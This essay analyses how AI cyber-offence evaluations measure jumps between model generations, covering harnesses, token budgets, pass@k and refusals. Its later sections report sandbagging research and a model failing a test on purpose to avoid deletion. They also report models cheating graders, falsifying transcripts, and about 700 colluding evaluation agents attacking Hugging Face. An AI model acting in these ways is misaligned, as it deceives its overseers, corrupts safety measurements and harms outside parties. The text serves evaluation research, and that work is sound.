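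Even an exact figure would describe success on only one network, and a slight improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its success on a long attack. To turn the result into a general measure of ability, AISI would need to know how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, and it has no common scale for them. The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Zero Energy had no intended route, so nobody could list its steps in advance. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes a way to score the difficulty of a whole attack scenario, building on a system for single tasks, but it is still at version 0.5.

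A model that solved Zero Energy in only some runs would also help AISI see whether success rose gradually across several models or appeared all at once. None of the three models AISI has reported on did this. All three come from OpenAI, and AISI plans to test models from other developers later. One of Anthropic's recent models might succeed in only some runs, or it might also solve the range every time.

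Failed runs can supply some of the missing detail. Sol may have failed to get into any machine, or it may have reached the research network and failed at the last obstacle. Both would count as zero, but Astra's advance would look much smaller in the second case. Recording milestones such as "controls one machine" or "has entered the research network" would distinguish the two cases without assuming a particular route.

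CyScenarioBench provides a graded comparison of these two models. Irregular's average on it rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed often, which would be unexpected from the perfect record on Zero Energy. The two tests use different scenarios, and a model may be completely reliable on one network and fail almost entirely on another, which is a good reason not to base an estimate of a jump on a single range.

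Success rates on Zero Energy can no longer distinguish between models at or above Astra's level, though time and cost still can for a while. About ten weeks after its predecessor's release, GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than two-fifths of that model's median time and money. Neither model failed a completed run, so the medians don't leave out time and money spent on failed attempts. But they depend on OpenAI's prices and server speed, so token counts would be a better basis for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens.

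### What kind of network did the models beat?

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and, as is usual in such tests, disabled the safeguards of all three models.

The largest difference from a well-run company is that no security team investigated alerts and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion, although protective software could block an action automatically. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would give a real team time to detect and stop the attack. *AgentCyberRange* found that the models it tested left warning signs when they faced defences. It is unclear whether the Astra models would do the same, and a range without defenders gives them little reason to avoid detection. RAND recommends adding active defenders to such tests, and AISI announced in April that it would also work on this.

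Zero Energy was also less secure than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine, which makes it harder to claim that the models broke in from outside. The effect on the comparison between generations is less certain. If all three models used the shortcut, Sol had the same head start as Astra and still failed where Astra succeeded. If only the Astra models noticed it, part of the gap between the generations comes from an unintended flaw in the test.

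AISI had to switch off one of Windows' stronger protections, which isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. These gaps may explain why attacks on a "hardened" network succeeded in every run, even though Irregular had found in September that GPT-6 Astra could not attack "fully hardened targets". "Hardened" probably means different things in the two tests.

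Other differences could make a real network easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own machines, while most organisations rely on outside cloud services to manage accounts and security. It also lacks employees to deceive and forgotten old systems, which real networks usually have and intruders often benefit from. But a large network takes longer to explore, and the objective in the range was narrow. An attacker who wanted to find and remove valuable research unnoticed would have more left to do.

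Zorz also reports AISI's view that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. The results are therefore a lower bound on what the models can do. The success rate on Zero Energy cannot rise further, so better elicitation would make attacks faster and cheaper, or lead to success on a harder network. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might supply the judgement that a model lacks at a difficult point.

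Astra's result is a lower bound on its ability against the simulated network, which had no defenders and a faulty router, and not against companies in general. The results also don't set a minimum size for the jump between models, because Sol's score of zero is a lower bound too. With a better harness or more time, Sol might have solved Zero Energy in some runs. The gap between the models would then be smaller than AISI's results suggest, even if Astra could also have done better.

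## How much of a measured jump comes from the testing effort?

A better harness for the new model can make a jump appear where there is none, and a tight budget can hide one that exists. These effects can be as large as a real jump. Early tests on InterCode-CTF reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Petrov and Volkov (2025) note in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that five weeks of elicitation raised this to 92% with the same model. A tester who compared the old 40% with the score of a slightly better successor in the improved harness would have reported a jump of more than 50 points.

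### Two models in two harnesses

Testers have to run both models in both harnesses to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Suppose a developer tested its old model last year in a simple harness and got 20%, and now tests a new model in a better harness and gets 55%. To interpret the 35-point rise, the developer also needs the old model's score in the better harness and the new model's score in the simple one. The middle columns of this invented table show those two scores.

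| What happened | Old model, old harness | Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | New model, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both helped | 20% | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| Mostly the harness | 20% | 50% | 25% | 55% |
| The two interact | 20% | 25% | 30% | 55% |

In the first row, the new model scores 20 points higher than the old one in either harness, and the new harness adds 15 points to either model. In the second row, the new model scores only 5 points higher, so most of the jump the developer reports comes from changing the harness.

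In the third row, the new model leads by 10 points in the old harness and by 30 in the new one, perhaps because it can use tools that confuse its predecessor. The interaction is the difference between these leads:

(55 − 25) − (30 − 20) = 20 points.

The new model scores 10 points higher than the old one in the old harness and 30 points higher in the new harness. Both figures are correct, so nobody can give a single number for how much of the 35-point jump comes from the model. A developer that had used its old harness for both models would have measured only the 10-point gain.

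Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran almost exactly this experiment on a Meta benchmark. In Meta's set-up, the model read a program and had to reply at once with an input that exploited it, without writing out any reasoning. Google's harness, Project Naptime, gave the model up to 16 steps, a code browser, a debugger and a way to run short programs. The table shows average scores out of 1 for a single attempt at the benchmark's buffer overflow tasks, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data.

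| Model | Meta's set-up | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The two models appeared equally incapable in Meta's set-up, but there was a very large gap between them in Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a more complex harness, because it has to use several tools in sequence without a mistake.

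But some of the gap may come from poor instructions. The Naptime prompt did not mention that the task was to exploit a vulnerability, and this seemed to lower the scores of smaller models most. When the researchers added one sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with twenty attempts. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly. An apparent interaction can therefore mean that the testers have still not got the weaker model to perform as well as it can.

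A matched comparison gives both models the same tasks, budget, number of attempts, scoring rules and safeguard settings. The harness is harder to match. An identical harness is unfair if its designers tuned it on one of the two models, but if each model uses its developer's own tool, the result reflects the quality of the tool as well as the model. ExploitBench's main results use one plain harness for every model, while ExploitGym uses the developers' tools. For successive models from one developer, a sensible compromise is to spend equal effort adapting the harness to each, including the older one.

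### What a better harness can add

In March 2025 Palisade Research invited outsiders to improve on its own elicitation. It held a contest with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, and offered $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had chosen 20 puzzles, expecting its in-house harness to solve about half. That harness solved 14, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The entries may have used different models, so differences between harnesses may not explain the whole gap.

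Teams that spent more time on their harnesses did not always score higher. One team spent about 500 hours and another spent 17, and both solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. With so few puzzles, the contest could not show whether the extra hours helped.

In a larger competition later that month, the team with the 500-hour harness solved 20 of 62 challenges. Palisade's entry based on Claude Code, which had solved 19 of 20 in the first contest, solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not built its harness for that. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do.

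By 2026, the general-purpose programming tools that AI developers sell had become strong harnesses. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench in both their plain harness and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. With Codex, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside V8's sandbox on 20 of the 41 flaws, compared with 13 in the plain harness, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. GPT-5.5 also completed its only full exploit with Codex.

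That is a useful gain, but Mythos Preview completed 18 full exploits in the plain harness, so harness quality explains very little of its lead at the top level of this benchmark. Harness quality matters more at the lower level, where Codex closed about a third of the gap between GPT-5.5's 13 flaws and Mythos Preview's 35.

### Token budgets

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its result on hacking tasks, because the model would lose track of what it had done or repeat the same mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models can make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

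Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that would take another 100 million.

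McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, from OpenAI's o3 to Mythos Preview. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds. However, they count a model as still improving if its success rate is growing by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low threshold.

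Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so a small token budget tends to shrink the measured gaps between models as well as lower their scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, in this case 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

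This is probably because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where a new model has the most room to improve. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, neither Opus 4.6 nor Mythos Preview would have completed it, and AISI would have missed the first complete attack.

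A larger token budget does not always change how models rank. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each open model matched the same closed models at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so an average can hide losses as well as gains.

Testers can learn more from the whole curve of success against tokens than from its last point, but a flat curve can mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to complete. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, was probably stuck, while the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

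Time limits raise the same problem. In ExploitGym's two-hour test, GPT-5.4 exploited 54 of the intended flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, both using Codex. Based on the averages that Wang and colleagues report, GPT-5.4's unsuccessful runs lasted about 107 minutes and GPT-5.5's about 73. The time limit therefore probably interrupted GPT-5.4 more often, and more time might have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.5 often stopped on its own, so prompting it to continue might have improved its result.

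### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds in 5% of single attempts has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If a developer reported pass@1 for an old model and pass@16 for a new one, the new model could appear 51 percentage points better even if the two were identical.

Using the same number of attempts for both avoids that error, but the number still affects how large a jump looks. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard for the model.

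| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 5% | 56% |
| Second generation | 20% | 97% |
| Third generation | 50% | over 99.9% |

The pass@1 score rises by 15 points with the second generation and 30 with the third. The pass@16 score rises by 41 points with the second and only 3 with the third. A developer could cite pass@1 to report truthfully that progress is speeding up, or pass@16 to report that it has nearly stopped.

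Real tasks differ in difficulty, which reduces the gain from repeated attempts. If a model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@1 and pass@16 are both 5%. A new model can therefore score higher than its predecessor on pass@1 but lower on pass@16, if it has become more reliable on some tasks and less varied in its approach to the rest.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 33 of its own successful solutions. After ten passes through this data, the model did better on its first attempt at the puzzles used for training. But its solutions had become less varied, and it did worse when it had many attempts.

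The formula for pass@k can also make rare successes look common. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With OpenAI's pass@12 from 16 attempts, a task that the model solved once counts as 75% solved, compared with about 6% in an average of single attempts.

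An attacker who studies a copy of a program on their own computer can restart as often as they like, so even pass@16 may underestimate their chance of success. Wei and colleagues use pass@1 for attacks where the effects of earlier mistakes persist, such as those on a live system that locks an account after a few wrong passwords.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens must also choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on programming, mathematics and other non-security tasks. In programming and mathematics, ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets they tested, and newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. If hacking is similar, tests that use many short runs will underrate new models compared with old ones.

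### Prompting and further training

ExploitBench also has a coached version, in which the harness sends the model extra messages during a run, prompting it to submit its work if it has gone 50 turns without doing so, to focus on the most promising goal when three-quarters of its turns are gone, and to continue if it stops early. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each model built primitives inside the sandbox.

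| Model | Plain harness | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching but far behind it with coaching. Some of Gemini's decline came from technical failures, which were about three times as common in the coached runs and ended many of those runs early. GPT-5.5 improved with coaching, which narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over it from 22 flaws to 15.

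With coaching, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 27 flaws instead of 21 but completed two fewer full exploits, and the average cost of a run rose by almost half. Each count comes from only three runs per flaw, so a difference of two exploits could easily be chance. Lee and Brumley keep the coached results separate because they partly measure how well a model follows instructions. The combined figure that Cheng and colleagues report is a better guide to what the model can achieve, but a fair comparison with another model requires testing that model with and without coaching too.

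Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker with little money could improve an AI agent's hacking performance. They started with a simple agent that solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles on a single attempt. Using eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, they raised its success rate to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The most effective method was to let the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions before trying again.

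This figure compares one attempt with several, so repetition accounts for part of the gain, but rewriting the instructions did beat plain repetition. After five passes of further training on the 33 successful solutions, the model also did better on the test puzzles than the original did, whatever the number of attempts. The puzzles came from a high-school competition and the model was far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages may not carry over, though the point about cost probably does, because none of the methods needed an expert or a stronger model.

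*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on selected examples). It estimated that matching the improvement from most of these techniques would have taken more than five times as much computing power in the original training, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as that training. The evidence came mostly from mathematics, programming and factual questions. The survey also found that many techniques worked only on sufficiently large models, which is the interaction in the invented example above.

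Any attacker can write a harness or a prompt, but retraining a model without restrictions requires a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces. For a closed model, only the developer and anyone who has stolen the weights can do this. Tests of an open model should include further training, since any attacker can do it.

### Refusals

Harnesses and budgets do not help if the model declines the task. If it refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of those it accepts, its score is

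(1 − r) × s.

Suppose an old model accepts every task and solves 40%. A new model could solve 60%, but its developer has trained it to be more careful, so it refuses 40% of the tasks and scores 36%. The jump then looks like a small decline. Refusals can also create a false jump. A model that refuses 40% of the tasks and solves half the rest scores 30% in its public version and 50% without safeguards, so comparing a public old version with an unrestricted new one can show a 20-point jump even if the two are equally capable.

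A model may refuse a task on one attempt and try it on another. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly those in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get results. AISI does not say how many tasks this affected. If a model or a filter blocks the same task every time, the task scores zero however many attempts it gets.

For ExploitGym's main experiments, Wang and colleagues had access to models with their safeguards disabled. For ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley tested eight public models through the developers' ordinary services and Mythos Preview under a special agreement. If safeguards held back some of the public models, part of Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench comes from this difference in access. The benchmark's audit looked for outright refusals, and Lee and Brumley do not list them among the main problems it found. A large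 effect is therefore unlikely, although a model can also give a weaker answer without refusing.

Refusals are clearly visible in the transcript, though deliberate underperformance may not be. Testers can count refusals and publish the number next to the score. They can also report the success rate on accepted tasks, but this doesn't fully correct for refusals, because the refused tasks may be harder or easier than the rest.

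### Should testers match a well-funded attacker?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what attackers could do with it, and attackers will not stop at the token limit the developer used in testing. Some developers accept this in principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy that the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". Extra resources matter more than usual in hacking, because attackers can easily check whether an attempt has worked and can earn money from successful ones.

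Computing cost is a weak reason not to measure the effect of testing effort. AISI spent about $10 on an average run with a 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 on the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,600 per model. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten runs cost about $850. Even running both generations in two harnesses would be cheap for a company that trains such models.

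Skilled people and time before release are scarcer. Testing also has no natural stopping point, since each further gain requires twice as many tokens. Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. This usually falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises as the remaining runs use up tokens without succeeding. The lowest point shows the most economical budget for an attacker with many targets. A government that wants to break into one network might spend far more.

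Testers also cannot match the better harnesses that attackers and hobbyists will have months to build after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used such harnesses to reveal more cyber ability than tests before release had found. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures that start at a measured capability below the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer is a matter of judgement, but past gains from elicitation offer a starting point. For example, a buffer of a few points would have been much too small for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF.

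Measuring a jump depends more on testing both models with equal effort than on testing the new one with maximum effort, as testers would to estimate the worst an attacker could do. But newer models often benefit more from tools and tokens, so a comparison at equal but low effort can still miss most of the difference. The safest course is to test both models at several levels of effort, up to the highest the testers can manage, and report how the gap changes.

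Published reports seldom show how much of a jump comes from the testing effort. In 2025 Wei and colleagues reviewed which aspects of that effort earlier evaluations had varied. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts in its tests of o3 and Anthropic allowed 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither varied the number of steps in a run, improved the prompts or workflow over several rounds, or trained the model further for the tests. A joint British and American government test of OpenAI's o1 did vary the number of steps, up to 100. By March 2026, AISI had found that some organisations stated their limits on tokens, turns, time or cost, but not consistently.

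Policies are often vaguer than test reports. The company that promised to take attackers' resources into account scored 75% for this part of its framework in the 2025 assessment. According to the assessment, the company had not specified what those resources were or how much computing it would use for fine-tuning. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its promise or treated two generations of its models alike.

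## Can a model's own behaviour distort the measurement?

Two models with the same harness and budget can still approach a test differently. One might fail a task on purpose, while the other might get the secret string by attacking the grading software instead of the target. Both scores would be wrong, and a bigger budget would not correct them.

A model can lower its score by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, or raise it by exploiting the test or its grader. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, makes both behaviours more likely, because a model can hardly plan to fail a test or fool its grader without recognising that there may be one. Awareness does not change a score by itself, and a model that recognises a test may still do its best, so awareness does not prove sandbagging or cheating.

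Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that careless training could also lead a model to sandbag without planning to. A developer that trains a model to stop refusing tasks may remove only the open refusals, leaving a model that fails quietly instead.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To study sandbagging, researchers need a model that they know is hiding its abilities. The simplest way to get one is to tell a model to do badly, as van der Weij and colleagues did in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). They found that leading models could underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, according to the summary in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026).

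In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to underperform instead of instructing them to. A password-locked model answers properly if the prompt contains a certain string and badly otherwise. Researchers can measure the model's real ability by supplying the password, then test how much of that ability they can recover without it.

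Further training on correct answers works well on models that hide their ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted approach and one that needs only a few demonstrations. That is too few to teach a model a new skill, so if a model's score rises steeply after this training, it probably had the skill already.

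Other methods change the model's internals. Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the noise has disrupted whatever was suppressing the model's performance. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) compared a model's internal states during honest and sandbagged answers, then set a few of them to their values from the honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and honest performance. It also worked on models that hid an ability to write code, which is closer to hacking than answering the usual multiple-choice questions.

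These results are less useful for a frontier model whose history is unknown. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each left a different internal signature, so a tester who doesn't know how the sandbagging arose might look for the wrong one. The methods also need access to the model's weights, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that a tester with that access can usually just fine-tune the model.

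One method of detecting deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, needs only the model's answers. Neuropsychologists use it to catch patients who fake memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies it to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that can't answer any of them should get about 25 right by guessing. If it gets only 10, it can almost certainly identify many of the right answers and is avoiding them. However, when the small models in that experiment were told to underperform, they favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, and this keeps the score near chance. The method also doesn't help with capture-the-flag tasks, where a guess is almost never right, so an incapable model and a sandbagging one both score zero.

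### AISI's auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues, at AISI and two other organisations, tested whether investigators could identify sandbagging models themselves. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two scored at least 10 percentage points lower on some tests unless they received a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages, that did not affect their accuracy. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

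| Phase | Methods the blue team could use | Time (person-hours) | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, prompting, reading internal states | 160 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | The same, plus further training | 80 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Skilled people with a month of combined working time could not make the methods reliable. Tossing a coin for each model would do as badly or worse about 19% of the time, so the result is not evidence that the methods are worse than guessing.

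Reading transcripts failed mainly because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model, so they made the ordinary mistakes of a less capable system. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger. But the distracting habits set off false alarms, and the blue team struggled to decide which probe results to trust.

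Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. That matters less for measuring a jump, because the tester mainly needs the right score and doesn't have to explain why the earlier one was too low.

Training removed the sandbagging only when the demonstration came from the same kind of task. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not remove it. This is a problem for the hardest cyber tests, since nobody can demonstrate a solution to a task that no person or model has solved. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Both of their sandbagging models also came from one base model.

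### Has a frontier model sandbagged on a cyber test?

No developer or outside tester has publicly shown a model distorting a measurement of its hacking ability. The known cases come from other kinds of task. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

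The most direct check for sandbagging in cyber tests covered only 300 transcripts, which Anthropic sampled at random from its automated cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1. Another model rated them for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If the rater would have spotted every case, sandbagging probably occurred in less than 1% of transcripts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), too few to affect a score much. If it would have spotted only one case in five, the limit rises to about 5%. Those cases could also all be among the hardest tasks, which separate one generation from the next.

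Nobody knows how many cases the rater would have spotted. Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and it relied on reading transcripts, which failed in AISI's game. But AISI's red team had trained the behaviour directly into its models, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that failed on purpose without such training might write out its reasons, which would make it easier to catch.

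*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In one example from this research, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. If models can do that much without writing anything down, the absence of suspicious written reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be.

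Outside checks are also incomplete. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

There is some evidence that sandbagging is harder on programming tasks. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that said they intended to underperform but then wrote correct code. It suggests this happened because code has to be valid and run, which leaves less room for a vague bad answer. I doubt this protects a long hacking test, where a model can fail by stopping early. Le and colleagues' locked coding models also show that training can make a model hide its programming ability.

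High scores are the most useful evidence of a jump, because a model that takes over a simulated network in every run is not sandbagging on that test. Its predecessor's low score is less reliable, since a predecessor that held back would make the jump look larger than it was. There is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol held back on AISI's hardest range, but its score of zero can't rule that out.

### When models exploit the test

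Cheating is much better documented than sandbagging. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model to search transcripts of its cyber evaluations for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems other than the target or probed the testing software for answers. The search probably missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

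AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of training matter more. A tester therefore cannot assume that cheating inflates two generations' scores equally. Asking the models whether they cheated does not help much, because they did not consistently admit it. They described cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

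AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no undetected cheating has affected their published results. This review takes time and does not always make a test's results usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol run by METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do.

A model can also benefit from a flaw in the test without breaking out of anything. Anthropic gave Claude models programming tasks whose files already contained the solution. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 made substantial use of the leaked answer without telling the user. If testers don't notice such a leak, they will overestimate the model's ability to solve the tasks itself.

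### The Hugging Face incident as a failed measurement

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym capability test with the models' cyber safeguards off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

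It usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. These agents could pass only by deceiving the grader. Within hours, the agents had found a way to get the secret strings without exploiting the flaws. They did not simply submit the strings, because they believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers.

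As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected, so the strings they already had would have passed. If the agents had submitted those strings, OpenAI would have recorded successes on tasks that no model could solve.

Even some honest-looking successes from those runs would be hard to interpret. Some agents worked together on the intended solutions, so a success could reflect the work of many agents instead of one. This violates the usual pass@k calculation's assumption that attempts are independent. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which is troubling because testers use transcripts to check everything else.

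If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 affected agents were at most 6% of the total. But they were concentrated on the hardest tasks and on impossible ones, where a few false successes matter most.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran an unreleased and very persistent research model, and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. We cannot tell which model was more likely to join without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

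Testers can detect cheating by deliberately including impossible tasks. A model should score zero on them, so any success reveals a loophole in the test, and the number of successes gives a rough idea of how much cheating has inflated the other scores.

### OpenAI's decoy test

After the incident, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. It set up forbidden targets as decoys in a simulated environment and recorded whether a model went after them instead of doing its assigned task. Without the public product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it had not just stopped trying.

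The 56% counts attempts on unusually hard tasks. It is not the share of Sol's ordinary benchmark successes that came from cheating. To see how cheating could affect a comparison, suppose a model properly solves a share s of the tasks. It tries to cheat on a share a of the rest, and a share g of those attempts succeed without anyone noticing. Its score is then

s + (1 − s) × a × g.

Suppose an old model properly solves 30% of the tasks and its successor, which never cheats, solves 42%. These figures are close to OpenAI's ExploitGym scores for Sol and Astra. Suppose also that the old model tries to cheat on 56% of the tasks it cannot solve. If none of these attempts earns credit, the successor leads by 12 points. If a quarter of them succeed unnoticed, the old model scores 40% and the lead falls to 2 points. If half succeed, the old model scores almost 50% and appears to be the better hacker.

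Nothing suggests that Sol's published score contains that much cheating, or any. If it contains some, Astra's real lead is larger than the published one.

Astra's clean record may also not carry over to other situations. After the incident, OpenAI strengthened its training against unauthorised actions and then tested Astra in a similar situation. Astra might behave just as well in unfamiliar situations, or it might have recognised this one. Similarly, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI have disagreed over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated.

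### What evaluation awareness can tell us

On 2 December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This looks like a huge increase on earlier models, but the published figures on awareness count different things:

| Model | What the figure counts | Rate |
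|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Evaluations it correctly identified | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
| Mythos Preview | Transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be in a test | about 29% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Audit transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice | 35% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice | 43% |
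| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | AISI test cases in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

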